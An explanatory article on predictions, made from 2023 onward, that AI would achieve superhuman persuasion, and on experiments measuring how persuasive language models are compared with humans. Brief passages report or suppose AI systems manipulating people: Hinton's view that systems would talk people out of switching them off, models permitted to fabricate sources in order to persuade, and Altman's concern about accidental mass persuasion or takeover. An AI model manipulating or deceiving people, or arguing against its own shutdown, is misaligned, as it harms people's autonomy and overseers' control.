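# Predictions of Superhuman AI Persuasion and What Experiments Have Measured

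## What was predicted in 2023, and what would make it true?

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe, prefer or do through communication, without force. The systems involved are mostly large language models, programs like the one behind ChatGPT that learn from large amounts of text and can write essays, answer questions and hold a conversation. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes the fears that persuasive systems could threaten elections and democratic institutions, and that an AI that cannot yet act in the world by itself could talk people into acting for it.

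On 24 October 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, wrote on the social network X that he expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", and that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes". (Some copies of the post carry the next day's date. It was late afternoon on the 24th in San Francisco but 1:19 in the morning of the 25th in Britain, which is the time on the copy in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*.)

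Altman's sentence makes three claims. The first is that AI will persuade better than humans can. The second is that this will happen well before AI outdoes humans at general intelligence, meaning intellectual work across the board. The third is that strange outcomes may follow. Altman would be right about the first and wrong about the second if AI overtook people at science, law and programming first, and at persuasion a year later.

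Altman gave no date, did not say which humans he had in mind, and proposed no test. "Well before" might mean one year or ten. The consequence is the vaguest part, since "may lead to" rules nothing out, and Lee (2023) pointed out in *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop* that Altman did not elaborate on it. This vagueness allowed people who commented on the post for Fox News the following week to reach opposite conclusions about the AI of autumn 2023. Phil Siegel, who founded a centre for disaster preparedness, thought that some AI technology had already reached the point Altman described. Aiden Buzzetti, who runs a political group called the Bull Moose Project, thought there was "nothing to it right now" and that a persuasive AI would be no different from a rhetorically gifted human. OpenAI came closer to a definition that December, when it set risk levels for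 persuasion in its first safety framework, and forecasters later based a question on those levels.

### Other predictions of the same year

On 16 May 2023, Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the ability of language models "to manipulate, to persuade" and to supply one-on-one disinformation was among his greatest concerns, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. Senator Josh Hawley had asked him about research in which a language model trained on the news that a particular group consumes predicted how that group would answer opinion surveys. Hawley worried that anyone who can predict opinion can also work out how to shift it. Altman shared the worry but expected people to adapt. He said Photoshop had fooled people for a while before they learned to doubt pictures, and AI would be "like that, but on steroids". When asked which models should need a licence, he suggested that the power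 to persuade or manipulate a person's beliefs would make a "great threshold", The Independent reported.

In an August post about elections, which Futurism covered, Altman wrote that "personalized 1:1 persuasion", combined with generated media, would be a powerful force. On 8 November, two weeks after the superhuman prediction, he sounded less sure. Deschamps (2023), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman raises concerns about AI's effect on future elections*, quotes him telling a technology conference that personalised persuasion worried him "because it's very unknown" how large its impact would be. This doesn't contradict his prediction, since an AI could be a superb persuader in conversation without changing the outcome of an election.

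Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind language models, left Google in May 2023 to speak about the dangers of AI, including manipulation. He told a conference that month that AI could learn to manipulate people by reading every novel and everything Machiavelli wrote. But Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* reports that he made his prediction conditional, saying that models will be very good at manipulating us "if" they are much smarter than us. In October, the interviewer in CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks* (2023) asked why people could not simply turn off a malevolent system, and Hinton answered that such systems would be "very good at convincing people". On this view, persuasive power comes with superior intelligence, not years before it.

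In *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization*, an April 2023 essay in *The Economist*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari treated the danger as already present, arguing that AI had gained a remarkable command of language, the material from which people make laws, money and religions. He asked what would happen once a non-human intelligence became "better than the average human" at telling stories and writing laws and scriptures, a modest threshold because it compares AI with ordinary people. His larger concern was intimacy, because a chatbot needs no feelings to make a person feel attached to it. He cited Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who lost his job in 2022 after publicly claiming that the company's chatbot had become sentient. If a chatbot could lead someone to risk a lucrative job, Harari asked, what else could it induce people to do? He did not say whether persuasion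 would come before or after general intelligence.

Of these three, only Altman made the claim about order. In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes (2021) had already asked whether powerful persuasion would arrive clearly before AI could make and carry out long-range plans. Barnes also defined what would count as powerful persuasion, which Altman did not. In the most demanding of the three definitions, a person talks to an AI for as long as they like, knowing beforehand that it is an AI, that it can fabricate realistic images and video, and that it may be lying. The AI is a highly competent persuader if there is about an even chance that the person comes away trusting it above their other sources of information and continues to do so for the next few days.

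The first of the two milder definitions is a companion that, after some months, influences a person's opinions about as much as a charismatic and opinionated partner would. The second is an assistant so reliable on everyday matters that the person lets it filter their news and turns to it for advice before friends. Barnes then gave odds that each of the three would be technically possible at least a year before long-range planning, if somebody spent around $100 million on the effort: 15% for the highly competent persuader, 30% for the companion and 30% for the assistant. Barnes called these numbers "very made-up", but they are still a useful comparison with Altman's unqualified "I expect". Barnes took the claim about which would come first seriously, spelled it out, and thought each version less likely than not. Part of the difference must come from the definitions, because winning a stranger's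 trust after warning them of lies is far harder than out-arguing a human by a few points on a survey.

### Why persuasion might come early

The best argument that superhuman persuasion will arrive early is that persuasion is easy to train. A machine learns a skill fastest when it can try many times and get a score each time, and an attempt at persuasion is easy to score by asking the listener's opinion afterward. Barnes calculated that $100 million, at $20 an hour, buys five million hours of people's time, enough for 30 million ten-minute conversations that each end with the listener reporting an opinion. A persuader can learn from exchanges that last minutes, whereas running a company means acting well over months, with results that arrive late and are hard to separate. The machine can also begin by imitating humans who are good at persuasion.

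Barnes also guessed that persuading most people takes fairly standard tactics: some rhetoric, some empathy, and signs of belonging to the listener's group. Language models are good at all of these, and none requires a long chain of careful reasoning. People had already attributed personality to much cruder programs, such as the 1960s chatbot ELIZA. There are also financial incentives to build persuasive AI. Barnes put digital advertising at hundreds of billions of dollars a year and propaganda at tens of billions, and the entertainment industry also has reasons to build attractive, lifelike characters.

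Software also has time to give many people the kind of personal attention that human persuaders don't have time for. This matters because friends and partners probably shape a person's views much more than advertisements do. An AI that was no better than a decent human in any single conversation could still have a very large effect by holding a great many of them, so "superhuman" could refer to the scale of its persuasion as well as its skill. The reasons Altman gave in the Senate, interactivity and the ability to model people, fit this argument. Harari added that it is pointless for a person to try to change a bot's mind, while the bot can keep refining its message.

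Barnes saw a weakness in the argument from training. What people say just after a conversation may not be what they believe, and it is a poor guide to what they will think or do next month. If the measurement that matters comes late, persuasion loses much of its advantage over other skills. For this reason, a commenter on the LessWrong post *Slightly super persuasion will do* reached the opposite conclusion to Altman's, guessing that superhuman ability in mathematics, programming and other fields with checkable answers would come long before superhuman persuasion. The commenter then became less sure, because language models already seemed somewhat persuasive. Much of the disagreement over which will come first depends on whether quick survey answers are a good enough training signal.

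### Why people might be hard to persuade

Some reasons to doubt these predictions do not depend on evidence from AI. Barnes argued that simple tricks that reliably override a stranger's judgement probably do not exist, because humans evolved among others who wanted to manipulate them, and those who were too easily fooled fared worse. Deliberate attempts to control or persuade people also have a poor record. MKUltra, the CIA's mind-control research programme, achieved little, though Barnes suspected it was also badly run. Canvassing and other political persuasion in the United States seemed to have small effects, if any, and only about 5% of Americans switched the party they leaned towards between 2011 and 2017.

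The fullest sceptical case of 2023 was *Misinformation reloaded?*, by Felix Simon at Oxford, Sacha Altay at Zurich and the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier in Paris. It was not a response to Altman's post, and it focused more on false and misleading content than on persuasion in general. Simon, Altay and Mercier examined three common fears: that generative AI would produce more misinformation, better misinformation, and misinformation tailored to each reader.

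More misinformation would change little, they argued, because consumption is limited by demand. Misinformation is already free and abundant, yet the average internet user consumes very little of it, and a small, very active minority consumes most. Attention is finite, and a false story has no effect if nobody sees it. Making misinformation better would also change little, since most people get their news from a handful of mainstream outlets and would never see it. AI can improve reliable news as well. Because reliable content is so much more common, the boost to misinformation would have to be 20 to 100 times larger than the boost to reliable content to shift the balance toward misinformation.

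Their argument comes closest to Altman's on tailored messages. They said that the main expense in targeting is reaching people, and that language models do not lower that cost. Studies of political microtargeting, the practice of fitting messages to demographic or political data, had found effects that were limited and varied with the context. The models of 2023 also had no direct information about the person they were addressing. The argument rested on a more general claim, for which they cited Mercier's earlier work, that political advertising has small effects and will continue to, "because persuasion is difficult". They suspected that the alarm came from assuming that other people are gullible, a bias that psychologists call the third-person effect.

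This argument is stronger on reach than on ability, since nearly all of it would hold even if an AI could persuade anyone of anything, as long as few people listened. The authors did not discuss the possibility that chatbots might form relationships with individuals at scale and then start to mislead them, which they called "entirely speculative". Two years later, Altman was saying that a tenth of the world would use ChatGPT in a given week. Those people had sought the chatbot out, which greatly weakens the point about the cost of reaching them, although it does not show that the chatbot was changing their minds. The authors also acknowledged that their evidence came mostly from rich democracies with competitive media. Simon and Altay (2025) returned to the subject after the 2024 elections in *Don't Panic (Yet)* and concluded that the large effects people had predicted had not occurred.

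### Altman's later worry: accidental persuasion

By October 2025 Altman was describing a different danger. In *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen for Conversations with Tyler, he said that most thinking about AI safety concerns either malicious people using AI to do great harm or an AI with its own goals deliberately seizing power. He found it scarier that AI models might "accidentally take over the world", a possibility he said got very little discussion. If most of humanity talks to a single model that keeps learning from those conversations, it might subtly convince people of something that neither the model nor any person intended.

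He distinguished this from the cases in which chatbots had fed the delusions of users close to a psychotic break, which he said were rare and which OpenAI could deal with. He kept thinking about a remark someone had once made to him, that nobody should believe they are immune to propaganda, because the propagandists may not have found the right thing for them yet.

Cowen was unconvinced. As a professor, he said, he found people pretty hard to persuade. "I hope you're right," Altman answered.

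Accidental persuasion does not need superhuman skill. In 2023 Altman compared a machine with a human at the same task, whereas in 2025 he described a nudge that might be tiny in each conversation but pointed the same way in hundreds of millions of them. Human persuaders, by contrast, have mistakes and biases that differ from one person to another. An experiment that pits an AI against a debater for ten minutes cannot detect the effect of such a nudge. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had given a similar warning in May 2023, when he sat beside Altman in the Senate and said that chatbots might manipulate people without anyone meaning them to. He cited early research in which people who wrote with the help of an opinionated language model shifted their own views.

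### Persuasion and manipulation

Altman's post mentions persuasion, Hinton usually spoke of manipulation, and Altman used both words together in the Senate. Persuasion is the broader term, covering any change in belief, preference or action that someone brings about by communicating, without force. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their reasoning. A doctor who shows a patient the trial results for a vaccine is persuading by giving reasons the patient can inspect, but inventing the results or playing on the patient's fear of being a bad parent would be manipulation, even if the advice is sound.

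A good purpose therefore doesn't make persuasion honest. Dawn Bloxwich of Google DeepMind, quoted on the University of Birmingham page, gives the example of persuading people to drop bad habits or eat better. An AI could do that honestly or dishonestly, and the person might end up equally healthy either way.

Honest persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) gives the example of an argument in which the speaker uses only true facts but selects them to suit one side. When researchers instruct a person or an AI to change someone's opinion, the persuader is likely to mix honest reasons with manipulative tactics, and researchers who study AI persuasion generally call the whole mixture "persuasion". An experiment that records only how far opinions moved can't distinguish evidence from fabrication, so researchers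 also have to check what the persuader wrote.

### Better than which humans?

In chess, "superhuman" means that no living player can beat the best programs. Persuasion has no world champion to compare a system with, and people use "superhuman persuasion" in at least four senses. Evidence that a system is superhuman in one sense may do little to show that it is superhuman in another.

- **Better than ordinary people.** The comparison is with members of the public, often other participants in the same online study, who may have little practice and little reason to try hard. Harari's "better than the average human" belongs here.
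- **Better than skilled or paid persuaders.** These are people who do it for a living, such as canvassers and salespeople, or who have shown a talent for it.
- **Better than the best experts tested.** The comparison is with the strongest humans whom researchers could recruit, for example champion debaters.
- **Better than any human could be.** The AI persuades people whom no human, however gifted, could have persuaded in the same circumstances.

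Experiments can test the first three readings, each more demanding than the last. The study described in *Import AI 462* (Clark, 2026) tested several of them at once, using random laypeople, laypeople selected through a tournament, and elite debaters as the human persuaders. No experiment of this kind can test the last reading, because however good the recruits are, a better persuader may not have taken part. The strongest human persuasion also may not happen between strangers, and no study gives its debaters years with the people they are trying to persuade. Barnes treated what the most charismatic humans could do, with plenty of information about their target and plenty of time together, as a lower bound on what is possible, and mentioned the effect that spouses have on each other's views.

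People switch between these readings. When Elon Musk wrote in October 2026 that many people would get "one-shotted by super persuasive super intelligences" (quoted by Tadepalli), he meant something close to the last one, in which a single encounter is enough to overcome a person. He also tied this to superintelligence, so his remark doesn't support Altman's prediction that superhuman persuasion would come first. Altman never said which reading he intended. The use of "superhuman" in chess suggests it means outperforming at least the best experts tested, which is the hardest standard an experiment can apply. Outperforming ordinary people is too low a bar, because plenty of humans do that.

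### How experiments measure persuasion

Suppose researchers want to know whether an AI can raise support for a new tax on sugary drinks. They ask each participant to rate their support from 0 to 100. Then they randomly assign each participant to discuss the tax with the AI, with a human persuader or with nobody. Afterwards everyone rates their support again.

Random assignment, which leaves the choice of persuader to chance, lets the researchers draw conclusions about cause. If participants picked their own persuader, those who chose the AI might be younger or more open to changing their minds, and that difference could be mistaken for an effect of the AI. With enough people, randomly assigned groups start out similar on average, even in traits the researchers did not measure.

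The control group consists of the people who hear no argument about the tax. They may chat with an AI about an unrelated topic, such as their favourite films, so that their experience is otherwise similar to everyone else's. Researchers need this group because opinions shift even without an argument, as people answer a repeated question a little differently or the questionnaire itself gets them thinking. The persuasive effect is the average final opinion in a group that heard an argument minus the average final opinion in the control group.

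With invented numbers, and every group starting at an average of 50:

| Group | Before | After | Change | Persuasive effect (after, minus control) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 50 | 51 | +1 | – |
| Talked to a human | 50 | 57 | +7 | 57 − 51 = 6 points |
| Talked to the AI | 50 | 63 | +13 | 63 − 51 = 12 points |

The human moved people by 6 points and the AI by 12, so the AI's advantage is 6 points. The AI's figure is 12 rather than the full 13 because one point of the shift would have happened anyway. The 12 points are an average shift, not the percentage of people who changed their minds. Everyone could have shifted by 12 points, or a quarter of them could have shifted by 48 while the rest did not move.

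One can describe the same result as "the AI was twice as persuasive". That would also be true if the human had achieved half a point and the AI one point, so readers learn very little from a ratio without the underlying points.

Researchers usually call these units percentage points because the scale runs to 100. Studies that use other scales, such as 1 to 7, often report effects in standard deviations instead. The standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. If it is 25 points in the example, the human's effect is 6 ÷ 25 = 0.24 standard deviations and the AI's is 12 ÷ 25 = 0.48. The conversion lets readers compare studies with different questionnaires, but the result is harder to picture. It can also mislead a little, because the spread is small on topics where people mostly agree, which makes the same shift in points look bigger.

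Measuring the AI's 6-point advantage reliably takes a large sample. With a spread of 25 points and 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error is about 2 points either way. With 100 people in each group, it grows to about 7 points, and the researchers could not rule out that the AI and the human were equally persuasive. Asking for each person's opinion beforehand and including it in the calculation narrows these margins. Large samples are especially hard to get in comparisons with experts, because champion debaters are scarce and each can hold only so many conversations.

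All of these numbers measure stated attitudes, which people report on a scale, usually minutes after the argument ended. Barnes distinguished the beliefs people truly hold, which guide what they do, from professed beliefs, which mainly show which group they belong to. Professed beliefs are probably easier to shift and matter less. Some participants may also work out what the study is about and give the answers they think the researchers want. A control group doesn't solve these problems by itself, but researchers can get closer to what matters by recording behaviour, such as whether people sign a petition or give away real money, and by asking again weeks or months later.

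Researchers also can't learn from a control group whether people would have listened outside the experiment. Participants have signed up, and the researchers usually pay them for their attention, so the experiment estimates the effect of a conversation on someone who has it. But Simon, Altay and Mercier were mostly arguing about how many people would ever have one.

In this example, the meaning of the AI's 6-point advantage also depends on who the human persuaders were. The AI is superhuman only in the weakest sense if the 57 came from other members of the public, but it meets the hardest standard that anyone can test if the 57 came from champion debaters who were trying to win. Neither result would show that persuasion had come first, because that also depends on what else AI could do by then.

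## Could early language models write more persuasive messages than people?

The first controlled comparisons between AI and human persuaders used static messages, which are single written texts that the reader cannot reply to. These experiments are easy to run because nobody has to hold a conversation with the participants. The models in them are now several generations old, but the results show how persuasive AI text was around the time Altman made his prediction.

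### GPT-3 against propagandists and the public

The earliest data come from December 2021, almost a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) compared six articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns from Iran or Russia with articles on the same topics written by GPT-3, an OpenAI model of the time. GPT-3 received a sentence or two containing each article's main point, plus three unrelated propaganda pieces as examples of style. One of the main points was that Saudi Arabia had committed to help fund the wall on the US–Mexico border. The 8,221 American participants first rated their agreement with the main points of four articles they had not read, as a control. They then read articles on the other two topics and rated their agreement with those main points.

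| What people read on the topic | Share who agreed with the main point |
|---|---|
| Nothing (control) | 24.4% |
| GPT-3, all articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3, leaving out two articles that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3, with better-written instructions and examples | 46.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3, better-written instructions and examples, best of three articles per topic | 52.7% |

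Without human help, GPT-3 was slightly less persuasive than the propagandists. With a little human help, it was about as persuasive, and the small differences in the third and fourth rows are not statistically significant. The AI did better only in the last row, which is the weakest evidence in the table because Goldstein and colleagues picked the best article on each topic after seeing how participants had responded. A real propagandist would have to guess which article would work best.

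The effects are very large for a single article. Probably few Americans had a settled view on who was paying for the wall, and a confident article can change people's views a lot when they know nothing that contradicts it. The human-written originals were also a modest benchmark, since they contained typos and grammatical errors and only 38.7% of readers found them trustworthy.

Propagandists later used the technology. *Generative propaganda* (2025) compared articles about the war in Ukraine that a Russian-backed site published before and after it adopted AI tools. Dolan (2025) reported in *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility* that the site produced much more afterwards and was no less credible or persuasive.

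People are harder to persuade on issues they have already thought about. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues tried this with GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 in three experiments on a total of 4,829 Americans in November and December 2022, reported in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (2025; preprint 2023). In the first, on banning smoking in public places, 50 members of the public wrote the human messages, knowing that the most persuasive writer would win $100. The AI messages raised support for the ban by 3.62 points on a 0–100 scale, and the human messages raised it by 3.36. In the second experiment, on banning assault weapons, the figures were 1.81 for the AI and 2.35 for the humans. The third found an effect of 3.15 points for AI messages on four other policies, including a carbon tax, but did not include human-written messages for comparison.

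Neither gap between AI and humans is statistically significant, but this is only limited evidence that the two are equally persuasive. On smoking, the results are compatible with anything from a human advantage of 1.6 points to an AI advantage of 2.1 points. That range is wide, given that the messages moved people by only about 3.5 points.

In the assault weapons experiment, 94% of those who read an AI message thought a human had written it. Readers still rated the AI authors as better informed, more logical and less angry than the human authors, and the humans as better storytellers. The GPT-3 messages hardly ever used the word "I". Bai and colleagues pointed out that their human writers were laypeople, and that political consultants might well have written more persuasive messages than GPT-3.

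On 9 April 2024 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*. Its researchers chose 28 topics on which few people have firm opinions, such as ethical rules for space exploration, and wrote one claim on each side of every topic. For each of the 56 claims, three people each wrote an argument of about 250 words, with a bonus for the most persuasive author. Five Claude models wrote arguments for the same claims. The study had 3,832 participants, and readers rated their agreement with a claim from 1 to 7 before and after reading a single argument. The human arguments scored highest on average, but their lead over Claude 3 Opus, the newest and largest of the models, was not statistically significant. Most readers gave the same rating after reading the argument or raised it by one point.

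Each Claude model's score was an average over four sets of instructions. The set that allowed the model to make up facts and sources was the most persuasive overall, so the average understates how persuasive the same model could have been for a dishonest user. The study's control was also weak. Anthropic tested arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and found that readers did not change their views. It did not measure how opinions on the 28 topics drift when people answer twice. The absolute size of the effects is therefore uncertain, though any drift should have affected the results for human and AI arguments about equally.

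The human writers in these experiments were amateurs, or propagandists with weak English. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 against persuasion experts instead. Both wrote messages on polarised American issues, with GPT-4 playing the role of a partisan. Among 4,955 participants, GPT-4's messages rivalled the experts' in persuasiveness.

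### Does a bigger model write a more persuasive message?

In Anthropic's data, each new generation of Claude was more persuasive than the one before. If that trend continued, models would soon overtake people. But generations differ in training as well as size, so the trend doesn't show how much size alone contributes. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) designed an experiment to measure this in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*.

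Researchers tested 22 openly available models with between 70 million and 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns during training and the usual measure of its size. They further trained all 22 on the same 10,000 general examples of following instructions, so that differences in later training would not affect the comparison. They also tested two leading commercial models, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. The makers of these two models keep their sizes secret, so the researchers assumed 300 billion parameters for each. Every model wrote three messages of about 200 words on each of ten American policy issues, for a total of 720. In April and May 2024, 25,982 American adults read one AI message, one human message or nothing, and then rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100. The ten human messages came from an earlier study that had found them persuasive.

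A model of average size for the sample, about 38 billion parameters, moved readers by 5.77 points. The effect grew by 1.26 points for each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of the parameter count, so doubling a model's size adds about 0.9 points and multiplying it by ten adds about 2.9. The returns therefore diminish as models grow. Going from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters takes 63 billion more, and the next 2.9 points would take another 630 billion.

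A logarithmic curve has no ceiling, because it rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase in model size, however expensive those increases become. Readers had other reasons to see a ceiling in these results. The clearest was the wording of the 2024 preprint, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, which described an "imminent ceiling" on how much more persuasive larger models could make a static message.

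That conclusion rested largely on an analysis of why bigger models did better. The researchers gave each message up to three marks: one for being legible, one for staying on topic, and one for arguing the assigned side. Models that averaged two marks or fewer persuaded nobody. Once the researchers adjusted for this score, model size no longer made a significant difference, and neither message length nor emotional and moral language predicted persuasiveness. Much of the apparent benefit of size may therefore have come from larger models writing competent short essays instead of nonsense. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus already had full marks, so they could not improve further in this way. Hackenburg and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance, and they warned that the score might only be correlated with some other quality that they did not measure.

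Direct comparisons gave similar results. The logarithmic formula predicts that a model with 300 billion parameters would beat one with 7 billion by nearly 5 points, but Claude 3 Opus was not significantly more persuasive than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen1.5-7B. This comparison is rough because only around 350 people read each small model's messages. No model's messages were significantly more persuasive than those written by people.

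The published version added a comparison of several possible curves. The one that fitted best by the standard statistical criteria flattens out, and it implies that a model with 30 trillion parameters would gain only 1.25 points over one with 300 billion. A power law implies a gain of perhaps 5 points. When the researchers left out one model at a time and predicted its result from the others, the average errors were nearly the same, at 1.40 points for the flattening curve and 1.51 for the power law. The forecast depends heavily on which curve is right, and the data are not sufficient to show which one is. The published paper is also worded more carefully than the preprint, saying that researchers "may soon reach an effective ceiling" for one-off messages from models of the current type.

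The experiment measured how model size alone affects the persuasiveness of a single short text. It did not test the same models in conversation, where they can answer objections, and the researchers thought it plausible that larger models had abilities they could not use in 200 words. Early evidence on whether conversation makes models more persuasive was mixed. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear gain from interaction, although larger experiments later found one.

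The extra training that the 22 open models received was not aimed at persuasion, so the experiment also left open how much such training could help. Hackenburg and colleagues put the models' ceiling at roughly 12 points and said that a model trained specifically to persuade might exceed it. The models also had no information about their readers. That may have mattered less, since Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, found no significant benefit when GPT-4 tailored its messages to the individual.

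### Two averages near zero

Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, found that AI and humans were about equally persuasive. *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?* (Huang and Wang, 2023) combined 121 randomised experiments with a total of 53,977 participants. AI matched humans overall but was less effective at changing what people intended to do. The paper appeared online in August 2023, two months before Altman's post, but it has little bearing on his prediction because it covered so many kinds of AI. A summary by CityU, Huang's university in Hong Kong, lists smart speakers, robot journalists, virtual influencers, recommendation systems and AI doctors alongside chatbots. The average probably reflects how people respond to machines in all these roles far more than how well a language model argues.

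*A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) included only studies that compared language models directly with human persuaders. Seven studies qualified, with 17,422 participants and 12 estimates of the difference between AI and humans. On average, AI was more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, which is half a point on a 0–100 scale if answers have a standard deviation of 25 points. The margin of error runs from about 1 point in favour of humans to about 2 points in favour of AI.

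An average like this may not match the result of any single experiment. If an AI beat humans by 8 points in live debates and lost by 8 when both wrote stories, the average would be zero. Something similar seems to be happening here, since Hölbling and colleagues estimated that 76% of the variation among their 12 results came from real differences between the experiments and the rest from chance. The oldest estimate comes from the GPT-3 propaganda experiment of 2021 and the newest from conversations with Claude models released in 2024 and 2025. Some experiments measured opinions on policy, while others measured whether people followed advice in a quiz, or merely how effective they thought a message was. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary participants to propagandists.

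When Hölbling and colleagues tested model, format and topic one at a time, none explained the differences. When they analyzed all three together, conversation came out ahead of static messages by about half a standard deviation, but GPT-3 also came out as more persuasive than GPT-4. That second result is hard to believe, and it could be due to how models, formats and topics were paired in the studies. Every GPT-3 experiment used static messages and every Claude experiment used conversation. Only GPT-4 appeared in both formats, and its static messages were about health while its conversations were about politics. With 12 estimates arranged like this, no calculation can reliably separate the effects of model, format and topic. The researchers warned that their combined analysis might be fitting noise.

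The second meta-analysis came out in December 2025, but its search for studies also ended early, on 22 May. It therefore missed newer conversation experiments, such as *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), and everything from 2026, including the comparison with elite debaters. It also left out Anthropic's measurement and the model-size experiment, even though the model-size experiment had more participants than the meta-analysis's seven studies combined. Its finding of parity is best read as a summary of a few early comparisons, most of which used models that were already out of date.

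### The 2023 prediction, judged on static messages

In these experiments, models matched laypeople at changing opinions, and in one they matched experts, but no model clearly outperformed people. This evidence alone does not justify calling AI superhuman at persuasion, even in the weak sense of reliably beating ordinary people.

The timing fits Altman's prediction better. In late 2022, GPT-3 still made mistakes in simple arithmetic, but its messages were already about as persuasive as those written by motivated members of the public. Persuasive writing was therefore among the earlier skills at which AI reached an ordinary human level. This makes it more plausible that persuasion would come early, but Altman predicted that AI would surpass people, and matching them is a much smaller achievement.

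The results also don't show that AI persuasion had reached its limit. A 200-word message may only be able to change a reader's opinion so much, whoever writes it. If so, a brilliant persuader and a competent one would score about the same, and an experiment with static messages could not detect a superhuman persuader. To test for one, researchers had to run experiments in which participants could argue back.

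## Do AI systems beat ordinary people in debate, and does knowing the opponent help?

Before ChatGPT, IBM Research built Project Debater, a system designed to debate people. According to Nature Asia's summary of the 2021 paper in *Nature*, the system searched an archive of 400 million newspaper articles and Wikipedia pages and used what it found to form opening statements and counter-arguments. People read transcripts of debates on topics such as subsidising preschool and scored the speeches without knowing who had made them. Only expert debaters scored higher than the system on opening statements. But Project Debater had yet to win a debate, and its builders concluded that debating humans was still outside the areas where AI does well. Noam Slonim of IBM told Scientific American, in *AI Can Now Debate with Humans and Sometimes Convince Them, Too*, that over 80 topics the system was "still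 somewhat inferior on average" to the experts.

Those scores measured how good a speech seemed to a reader, not whether it changed anyone's mind, and IBM had needed a purpose-built system to earn them. Two years later, GPT-4 could argue either side of almost any question after a short written instruction, so researchers could have a general-purpose model debate hundreds of people and measure their opinions before and after.

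### GPT-4 against members of the public

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, recruited 900 Americans between December 2023 and April 2024 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants gave their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Software then matched each of them with an opponent, either another participant or GPT-4, and gave the pair one of 30 propositions, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5, and the software then randomly assigned them a side to argue. They had four minutes to make their case, three to answer their opponent's and three to conclude, after which they rated their agreement again.

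In half of the 600 debates, the opponent could also see the participant's survey answers. GPT-4 had instructions to use them "astutely" to choose arguments that would work on that person. This gives four kinds of opponent, with 150 debates for each. The results compare each kind with a human who had no personal data:

| Opponent | Change in the odds of agreeing more with the opponent | 95% margin of error |
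|---|---|---|
| Human, no personal data | (baseline) | – |
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4, no personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |

Only the last row differs significantly from the baseline. Without personal data, GPT-4 did a little better than people, but the margin of error runs from a modest human advantage to a large AI advantage, so we can't tell from this experiment whether there was any difference. Human debaters got no measurable benefit from having information about their opponent, perhaps because they had to read and use it in limited time.

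The 81.2% is a rise in odds, so the share of people who agree with their opponent rises by less than that. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If, for illustration, 30% of people who debate a human end up agreeing with their opponent, the odds are 30 ÷ 70, or about 0.43. An increase of 81.2% takes them to 0.43 × 1.812, or about 0.78. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds turns them back into a probability, and 0.78 ÷ 1.78 is about 44%. About 44 people in 100 would therefore end up agreeing with the informed GPT-4, compared with 30 for a human opponent. If only 10 in 100 agreed with the human, about 17 would agree with GPT-4.

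Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), who study AI persuasion, make this mistake in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*. They describe the result as an 81.2% increase in the probability of persuasion, which would have raised the 30% to 54%.

The other number that people quote, 64.4%, is the same result in a different form, since 1.812 ÷ 2.812 = 0.644. If we randomly pick one person who debated the informed GPT-4 and one who debated a human, and one of them ended up further on the opponent's side, there is a 64.4% chance that it was the person who debated GPT-4. The chance would be 50% if the two opponents were equally persuasive. The figure is not the share of people who changed their minds or the share of debates that GPT-4 won (nobody declared a winner). It also excludes ties, which may be common on a five-point scale.

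Salvi and colleagues also ran a simpler calculation, which they considered less suitable for five-point answers but easier to picture. In it, the informed GPT-4 moved people 0.36 points further than a human did. That is about 9% of the four-point distance between the lowest and highest answers, with a margin of error from 3% to 15%.

All of these figures compare one opponent with another, because the experiment had no control group that skipped the debate. Every participant spent ten minutes defending a side, and people tended to move towards the side they had defended, except when their opponent was the informed GPT-4. Defending a view may make people more convinced of it, in which case an opponent had to overcome that effect before moving them the other way. Someone reading a 200-word message hasn't just been defending the opposite view, so these 9 points are not comparable with the effects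 of static messages.

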